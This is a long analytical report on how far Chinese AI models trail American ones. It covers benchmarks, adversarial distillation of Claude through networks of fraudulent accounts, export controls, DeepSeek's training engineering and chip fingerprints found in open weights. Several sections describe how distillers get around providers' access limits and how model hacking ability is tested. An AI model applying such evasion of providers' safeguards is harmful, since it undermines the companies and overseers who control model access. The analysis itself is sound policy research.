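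Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. This finding comes from Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026), which *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists as 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. With a 39-point lead, the American model's answer can be expected to be preferred about 56% of the time.

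That is a small advantage, but most people ask questions that several models can answer well, so their votes depend on clarity, layout and tone. Preference rankings are therefore a poor guide to which model could do original mathematics, though they are a good way to predict which chatbot people will enjoy using.

Tests with right answers have a different weakness. Many developers know the questions in public benchmarks, so their models may do better on them than on similar work elsewhere. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Ihle thinks Chinese labs may be unintentionally training their models to do well on the public tests.

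The size of the measured gap can depend heavily on the choice of tests. According to aicentral's *A week of new models*, DeepSeek estimated in its own report that its V4 Pro was three to six months behind the best American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, and by scaling01's count, the model beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. Developers choose which results to publish, so such lists probably make their models look stronger than they are.

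The gap doesn't always widen when test questions are private, however. The files and tasks in AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, are private, and Kimi K3 still ranked second, behind Fable 5. It averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, so some of its success may come from using more computation on each answer. But its ability at office work seems to be real, because it hadn't seen the questions.

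### Cyberattacks and other long tasks

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe two joint tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall. It made some progress on many of the flaws but never ran its own code on the target. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert around 20 hours to attack.

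Chris McGuire said at an event published by CFR that the assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking. The institutes call their results preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone but used more tests for the other models. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so ordinary users can't get the same performance from them.

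UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap on both short and long tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as American models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a long task in a simulated network, it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Both gaps fall within the four to seven months AISI reports for 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

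Long tasks can widen the gap between two models because errors accumulate. If one model succeeds at each step of an attack 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, the two would look almost equal on a test of single steps. Over 32 steps in a row, the first would succeed in 52% of attempts and the second in 19%. The effect is usually smaller in practice because models can retry a failed step, but it matters for any work that AI does without supervision, including research.

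### Models that outsiders can't test

Nearly all these comparisons use model release dates, which hides part of the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured gap. In an intermediate case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it to only about forty partners, according to aicentral, so the public could not compare it with other models.

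The two-month figure is one analyst's estimate, and outsiders have little to check it against. A smaller bias runs in the other direction. UK AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not adjust its methods to get the best performance from them.

### The 13-month calculation

The best-known attempt to explain why the gap isn't larger is an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that distillation recovers about half of a 13-month American lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculates the lead expected from the top American labs' 16-fold compute advantage, based on how ability has risen with compute in the past. It then compares that lead with the gap of about 6.5 months on the ECI.

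IFP separately estimates the effect of distillation, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1 and small models. That effect is also about 6.5 months, which accounts for the whole difference.

Small changes to the inputs would spoil the match. The simple delay formula predicts a gap of either 13 or 10 months, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If 10 is right, the prediction exceeds the measured gap by only 3.5 months. If the prediction is 13 months but unreleased models make the true gap closer to nine, the difference is four months. With both changes, only one month is left for distillation and all other factors to explain.

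The calibration also extrapolates far beyond DeepSeek's experiments, which used DeepSeek's own model as the teacher, with full access to its reasoning, and small models as students. A Chinese lab that distills Claude sees less of the reasoning and is trying to improve a model that is already among the best in the world. Distillation could help such a lab much less, or it could help more if the lab also uses Claude to check its own model's work.

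Even if the 13-month figure is right, it is the effect of the whole difference in compute, not just of export controls. Some of that difference comes from American companies' larger budgets. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with plans by four American companies to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, but they would be unlikely to match that.

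### Evidence of distillation

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies allegedly used networks of fraudulent accounts because Anthropic does not sell to them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

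Later campaigns were larger. SCSP also reports 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks in spring 2026, which Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times. SCSP warns that the figures it uses are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, though OpenAI and Google have described similar activity.

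CNAS cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models process). DeepSeek is thought to have used only about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. This suggests that the companies collected enough text to matter. But DeepSeek made only about 150,000 of the exchanges, which would have given it one to four billion tokens if they were of average length.

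The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to which company has the best model. MiniMax made 13 million and Moonshot 3.4 million, yet Moonshot went on to release Kimi K3. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was the strongest Chinese model when it came out in June 2026, is not among the four companies in SCSP's count. This may be partly because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects. CNAS points out that once one company releases an open model trained on the outputs of American models, every other Chinese company can learn from it.

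CNAS thinks skilled companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to pay for distillation if it did not work. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show that the benefit is as large as six months. Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders don't have the data and that each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

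Patterns in test scores can't settle the question either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other work. A model trained on another model's answers learns mainly the skills those answers cover. But CNAS says the same unevenness would appear if Chinese developers with few chips concentrated on the most profitable skills.

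The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025 because each release follows a round of copying. The steady lag is weak evidence for this, because a follower with a constant fraction of the leader's compute would also stay a constant number of months behind, even without copying any answers.

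The timing doesn't fit especially well with distillation as the explanation for the narrowing gap. SCSP's approximate readings of the ECI show the American lead falling from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The largest distillation campaigns Anthropic has reported came in 2026, after most of the gap had closed. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but SCSP itself says that convergence does not establish causation, and it credits Chinese engineers with real advances.

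### Denials and the standard-practice objection

Ahmed reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. When the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and using banned chips, China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan. Beijing also complained of American "hegemony" in AI and accused American companies of copying Chinese models, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

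Others object that distillation is normal. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) argues that American companies routinely distil one another's models and that learning from a model's answers is very different from stealing its weights. Technology companies made a similar point in an open letter that OpenAI later signed. According to CEPA, they described distillation as a technique every major lab uses and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful copying.

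CNAS and SCSP agree that distillation is common but object to the false accounts and evasion of access limits. Whether Chinese companies broke the rules makes little difference to how much they learned, and distillation can narrow the gap even if it is legal. It helps a follower more than a leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

According to Daily Maverick, the White House conceded in an April 2026 memo that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals.

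### Other ways to close the gap

Chinese developers can also learn from published research, which may help them more than distillation does. By the delay formula, the free movement of ideas could be saving Chinese labs up to nine months, even without any distillation. The saving is probably smaller, because the leading American labs keep many methods secret.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. The term covers distillation, published ideas, leaked secrets and training data that gets cheaper after a few months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft has an estimate for distillation alone that is close to IFP's. He told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

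Better engineering is a weaker explanation for the small gap in ability, since American labs can adopt whatever Chinese labs publish. Its effect is clearer in prices. At advertised rates, one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to UK AISI. DeepSeek's model got less far than the other two, but 70 attempts with it would cost about as much as one with Claude.

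Chinese labs don't seem to have an advantage in talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much. Skilled engineers explain how Chinese labs can follow so closely, but not why these labs do better than their compute predicts, because the American labs have skilled engineers too.

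RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any one training run. A lab with few chips can still put a large share of them into its best model and use fewer elsewhere. Denain and Wu's results are loosely consistent with this. They estimate that final training runs took a slightly larger share of research spending on compute at Z.ai than at OpenAI, but in their formula the difference would save Z.ai only about a month. If the chip shortage mainly limits how many customers Chinese companies can serve, benchmarks would miss most of the harm.

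### Cutting off the copying

ByteDance's ban on distillation is a rough test of what happens without it. Hindustan Times reported that Zhang Yiming, who imposed the ban, acknowledged in July 2026 that it was causing the company to fall behind. This suggests that distillation helps, though Zhang did not say by how many months and had an interest in explaining away disappointing models.

American labs are now trying to stop other developers from distilling their models, or training new models on their outputs. They hide more of their models' reasoning and have become better at detecting suspicious accounts. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that it has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways round the new defences. These defences may reduce Anthropic's revenue by 5–7%.

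If IFP is right and the defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months as Chinese labs run out of recent American data. It should grow much less if published ideas and cheaper training data matter more. A wider gap in 2027 would be hard to interpret, though, because the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips only weeks after Anthropic described its new defences in October, and either change could explain it.

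## Evidence from Chinese developers: statements, technical reports and model weights

Chinese developers know how many chips they have and what they would do with more, but they publish little about either, so outsiders have to estimate. Most developers also have a reason to exaggerate a shortage or play it down. Their technical reports and released models are harder to tailor to an audience than their public statements. This evidence suggests that a lack of computing power holds them back and that the leading developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. Several of them probably also had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for export to China.

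### What developers say limits them

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been unusually open about the chip shortage. In an earlier remark quoted by IFP, he said that bans on chip shipments were a problem for DeepSeek but money never had been. In May 2026 he spoke to investors for about four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, he called computing power the biggest constraint and said that the main gap with the United States was in resources, not know-how. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*.

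Liang also said that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and had a twentieth of the compute, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The simple delay formula gives about 14 months for a 20-fold disadvantage, if both sides use the same methods and their effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. But tests of released models show an average gap of only seven months. Liang may have been taking into account models that American labs had not released. He was also raising money, and investors are more likely to pay for chips if they think chips will close a large gap.

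He said that research on reasoning methods uses few chips and mainly needs ideas. But he estimated that training a model with 800 billion active parameters would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, roughly six times the computing power he said DeepSeek had.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said the opposite when it launched its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025. According to Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські стартапи здешевлюють ШІ* (2025), the company said it already had enough computing power and did not plan to buy more chips. It was preparing to go public and the United States had recently blacklisted it, so it had good reason to reassure investors. It also stressed that GLM-4.5 could run on just eight H20s, but that is weak evidence of what chips it would need to develop the model's successors.

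IFP reports that Chinese technology companies repeatedly name the chip shortage as their greatest bottleneck. But IFP favours strict controls, and the companies may hope that complaining will get the controls relaxed. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3, because it was running out of GPU capacity. That decision is better evidence than the companies' statements, because a company has little reason to turn away paying customers unless it can't serve them.

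Chinese developers have a legal reason not to disclose some of the chips they have. Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that if DeepSeek admitted using H100s in its own data centre, it would be confessing to breaking US law. It could discuss its H800s freely, because Nvidia sold them to China legally until October 2023.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its 2024 model, describes in detail how the company worked around the main weakness of its H800s, which was the slow links between chips. V3 is therefore an example of adapting to slow links, not to slow processors.

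V3 uses a mixture of experts. Most of its 671 billion parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts, and in most layers the model chooses eight out of 256 experts to process each token, plus one that it always uses. Only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and token, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

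With every parameter active, training would have taken 18 times as much computation. But such a model would probably have been more capable, so the saving for a given level of capability is smaller than 18-fold.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the data to store and move, and the H800 can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. But an 8-bit format has at most 256 different values, so if one scale has to cover numbers from 0.001 to 1,000, the smallest ones round to zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that a large number would affect rounding only in its own block. It also added up the results at higher precision and kept the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding in longer formats.

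A mixture-of-experts model needs fast links between chips because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on four servers. The token crosses the slow network to each server once, and faster links then distribute it among the chips inside. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips could process one batch of data while another was in transit. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores to manage this traffic, which left fewer for the model's arithmetic.

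Training V3 took almost 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that V3 cost $6 million. OKdiario notes that the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the price of the chips, which would be about $61 million at $30,000 each.

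These figures also show that V3 was cheap to train mainly because its design needed relatively little computation. The chips averaged about a third of their top 16-bit speed, which is close to normal for a large training run. DeepSeek's work on the links between chips helped it reach that speed even though the links had been slowed to comply with US export rules.

### Would these methods have appeared without the controls?

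Kumar and Sahu, in *From Chips to LLMs*, argue that Chinese developers turned to efficient designs, including mixture of experts, because they could not easily buy Nvidia's GPUs. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* similarly attributes a surge of innovation in China to fear of being cut off. Neither tests whether developers would have done the same with more chips.

The main methods are older than the controls or came from countries that the controls did not affect. Google researchers published an influential mixture-of-experts design in 2017. The French company Mistral, which could buy chips without restriction, released an open model of this kind in December 2023, a year before V3. Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 because customers everywhere wanted cheaper training. DeepSeek was unusually early in using 8-bit training for such a large model, but other developers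 had the same financial reasons to try it.

The work on links is more plausibly a result of the controls, because Nvidia slowed the H800's links to comply with them. But Nvidia slowed only the links inside a server. The network between servers was no worse than in a typical H100 cluster, and much of DeepSeek's scheduling was meant to hide delays on that network. An American company with H100s would also have benefited from this scheduling. The controls probably led DeepSeek to do some of this work sooner and more thoroughly, but there is little reason to think that developing the methods required the controls.

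By the time DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, it was also working with Huawei. V4-Pro, the larger version, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek prepared the model before release to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Kumar and Sahu report that eight Chinese chipmakers had it working on their hardware the day it was released.

Sources disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Kumar and Sahu cite several sources reporting that it used a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei 910Cs. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia’s best chip despite US ban*. The official gave no source and predicted that DeepSeek would remove any technical signs of the chips it had used.

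### Traces of Blackwell chips in model weights

Over 40% of AI models come with no indication of the hardware used to train them, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a method for learning more about training hardware from the weights of open models.

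Before training starts, software fills the model with random numbers. It generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The GPU divides this job among its processing cores, each running 2,048 parallel threads. Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, such as the H100 and H800, have 132 cores and therefore 270,336 threads. A B200, from the Blackwell generation, has 148 cores and 303,104 threads.

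In simplified terms, each thread fills one position in the model, and after the last thread has filled its position, the first thread fills the next empty one. On a B200, thread 280,000 fills position 280,000 in the first round, but on an H100, thread 9,664 fills that position in the second round. The same seed therefore puts the numbers in different positions on the two chips.

Training changes nearly all of these numbers, but a few survive, such as those for words and symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Six recent models from four Chinese developers matched Blackwell chips:

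| Models | Cores | Matching Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Earlier models from the same four developers | 132 | Hopper generation |
| Latest models tested from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun | 132 | Hopper generation |

A Hopper result doesn't show whether a developer used restricted chips, because the H100, H200 and H800 leave the same trace.

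The evidence that Blackwell chips created the starting weights is strong, especially for V4-Flash. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a real B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving numbers and the B300 failed. A search of six trillion combinations might match a handful of numbers by luck, but not hundreds of whole rows. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

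The only alternative the researchers found is an AMD chip, the MI300X, configured to use 148 or 152 cores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, they ruled this out for V4 by examining the numbers themselves, and there is little reason to configure an AMD chip this way. Such chips also need a licence for China, so this explanation would not clear the developers of using restricted hardware.

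Outside checks of the results are incomplete. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results but does not name the researchers, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. According to Soha, the code is public, but as of mid-November it came with data for only five sets of weights, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real GPUs.

Whether the models were trained on Blackwell chips is less certain. A developer can create a model's starting weights on one machine and train it on another, but would normally use the same cluster for both. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers therefore consider training on Blackwell likely but not proven.

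The weights also can't show where the chips were or who owned them. For example, there are two accounts of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, The Information reported that Moonshot linked eight-chip Blackwell servers in the data centres of two Chinese firms. The White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot used GB300 systems in Thailand. Kimi K3's weights match a GB200 or GB300, which fits Kratsios's account better because eight-chip servers normally contain B200s or B300s. However, Moonshot could have started the model on one system and trained it on several.

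Location matters because renting Blackwell chips abroad was still generally legal when these companies trained their models. Fernholz therefore cautions in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the findings don't show a breach of the law. Some renting may have breached the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it, but the weights can't show that either.

The Vanguard found no comment on the analysis from any of the four developers. DeepSeek had also not immediately responded to the earlier accusation about Blackwell chips. This silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that rented its chips legally might still not want to tell the US government where they were.

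The researchers also estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 3,000 for V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3, though they say they are not confident in these numbers. Each of those two clusters would cost $200–300 million to buy. V3's $5.6 million figure assumed rented chips, so it is not comparable with these purchase prices. If DeepSeek had rented 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months at $4 an hour, V4-Pro would have cost $17–26 million, or three to five times as much as V3.

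### Training and inference on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a leading model on Huawei chips failed. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025) reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology, and that the failure had delayed its next model. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. Z.ai said in one job advertisement that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips. This is an exception, though image generators are usually much smaller than the leading language models.

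Inference has gone better. Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, and that demand from DeepSeek's business customers is 3 to 10 trillion. DeepSeek's free chatbot adds to that demand, but the chips could plausibly meet most of the total.

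Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much inference as Huawei's 950DT and eight to ten times as much training. Training is harder to spread over many weaker chips, because one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others.

Liang was more optimistic. In *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解*, 張 reports him as saying that Huawei's 950 systems could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on performance and price, and that the only problem was producing enough of them. This is consistent with his ratio of four chips to one, because a Huawei system can match an Nvidia rack by using many more chips. But Huawei had planned the 950DT, the version for training, for late 2026, so the chips DeepSeek had in May were probably 950PRs. DeepSeek would have learned more about inference than training from those.

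The delivery company Meituan has the best claim to have trained a large language model on Chinese chips. It says it used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators to train LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time. Meituan said each accelerator had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that the chips were Huawei's older 910Bs or something similar. They estimate that the run took 10²⁵ operations and 1.7 million chip-days, or about a month with 50,000 chips. By those figures, each chip performed about a fifth as many operations a day as each of DeepSeek's H800s did in training V3.

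Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of LongCat during training, which would be impressive with so many chips, but outsiders can't verify this. It also designed LongCat to suit its hardware, for example by storing common word patterns so that the chips had less to calculate. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well short of the best models. LongCat shows that developers can complete a large training run on Chinese chips, but with a considerable loss of efficiency.

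A model like Kimi K3 would be harder to train. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 950DTs could complete its main training run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five. The developer would also need the cluster for months of experiments.

### Delays reported after the November 2026 rule

A week after the limit on renting took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai was late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The company had planned to release it in November, but released only a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. One person familiar with the matter said that American defences against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and that the limit could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.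 Ahmed attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but a model due in November would have been almost finished before the limit existed.

Moonshot expects to be affected more because it prefers to rent chips overseas. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would normally appear around January 2027. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027, and that the interval between major releases could double to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power. The person said Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall.

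That is a delay of about six months, compared with the six weeks to two months that the loss of rented chips implies for Chinese models in general. The difference is plausible for a company that depends so heavily on rented chips. But Moonshot's forecast is based on a complete cut-off, while existing operators have until February 2027 to get licences and BIS may grant some. The sources are also anonymous, and a company that expects to be late may have a reason to blame US restrictions.

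Moonshot is already looking for alternatives. It has stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe, although the same limit applies there, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It has also reportedly started distilling models from Google and Meta, because Anthropic and OpenAI have made theirs harder to copy.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two American measures to take effect at different times. He says less distillation should first slow the smaller updates that developers make by refining an existing model. The limit on renting should do more to slow flagship models, which developers have to pretrain from scratch. By that reasoning, the late arrival of GLM-5.5 is not yet evidence that the chip rule works, and Kimi K4 will be a better test.

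## Before-and-after evidence: the H20, the H200 and company data

The US government stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 in December. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reports show how Chinese purchases changed with the American rules. The ban ended sales almost at once, but lifting it did little to revive them because the Chinese government was by then restricting imports too.

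A before-and-after comparison is only as reliable as its assumption about what would have happened without the change. Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips in the year before a ban and 20,000 in the year after. If it would otherwise have bought 100,000 again, the ban reduced its purchases by 80,000. If AI was booming and it would have bought 200,000, the reduction was 180,000. If its own government would have blocked the purchases anyway, the ban may have had no effect. Researchers usually handle this by subtracting the change at similar companies that the rule didn't affect. No country is similar enough to China for that comparison, so the evidence on the H20 and H200 is mostly timing, prices and other events in the same period.

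### The H20: banned, allowed, then refused

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s between February and April 2025 and could not ship another $2.5 billion because of the ban, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*. Separately from those lost sales, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and parts it had promised to buy, according to NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings*. It had first expected that charge to be $5.5 billion.

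Even the "before" figure is hard to establish. The H20 earned Nvidia $12–15 billion in 2024, or $3–4 billion a quarter, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Without the ban, sales in early 2025 would have been about twice that quarterly rate. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were rushing to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's new models, and some buyers may have ordered early because they expected a ban. The estimated loss therefore depends on whether sales would have stayed that high. Kress assumed they would and expected to lose $8 billion in the following quarter.

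Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia sold no H20s to China between May and July, though it sold some of the stock elsewhere. In July the administration promised licences. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that the administration did so during a trade truce in which China agreed to release more rare earths, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip".

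The Commerce Department's worst licence backlog in more than 30 years then held up hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. Chinese officials also told companies not to buy the H20, citing security risks, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that Nvidia still thought it could sell $2–5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if restrictions eased.

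Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call attributes this to geopolitics and stronger competition in China, and says large orders never came. The American backlog can explain slow sales in August but not the lack of large orders. Beijing's discouragement is a better explanation, although some buyers may have been waiting for a better chip.

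### The H200: licences without deliveries

The H200 is the closest thing to a test of loosening the controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) made licences possible for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, but almost none of these chips shipped over the next six months.

A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports that they had received nothing. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that shipments to mainland China and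 Hong Kong were "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

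| Quarter | US policy | Nvidia's sales of these chips to China | Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Apr 2025 | H20 stopped in April | $4.6 billion | $44 billion |
| May–Jul 2025 | H20 stopped until July | None | $47 billion |
| Aug–Oct 2025 | H20 allowed | About $50 million | $57 billion |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | H200 allowed from December | No H200s | $68 billion |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | H200 allowed | No H200s | $82 billion |
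| May–Jul 2026 | H200 allowed | Under $1 billion | $96 billion |
| Aug–Oct 2026 | H200 allowed | $2.4 billion | $116 billion |

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records in November. Chip companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, similar numbers from AMD for ByteDance and Tencent, and almost 100,000 from the two companies for the ride-hailing firm Didi. These orders are marked "not shipped" in the records. Baidu had approval for 43,000 chips and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

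Full delivery of the approved chips would have provided at least as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, assuming the approved chips were all H200s or MI325Xs.

Many H200s seem to have reached Hong Kong but not mainland China. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, and another source said several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). These reports fit Grunewald's estimate that 40,000 have reached the mainland.

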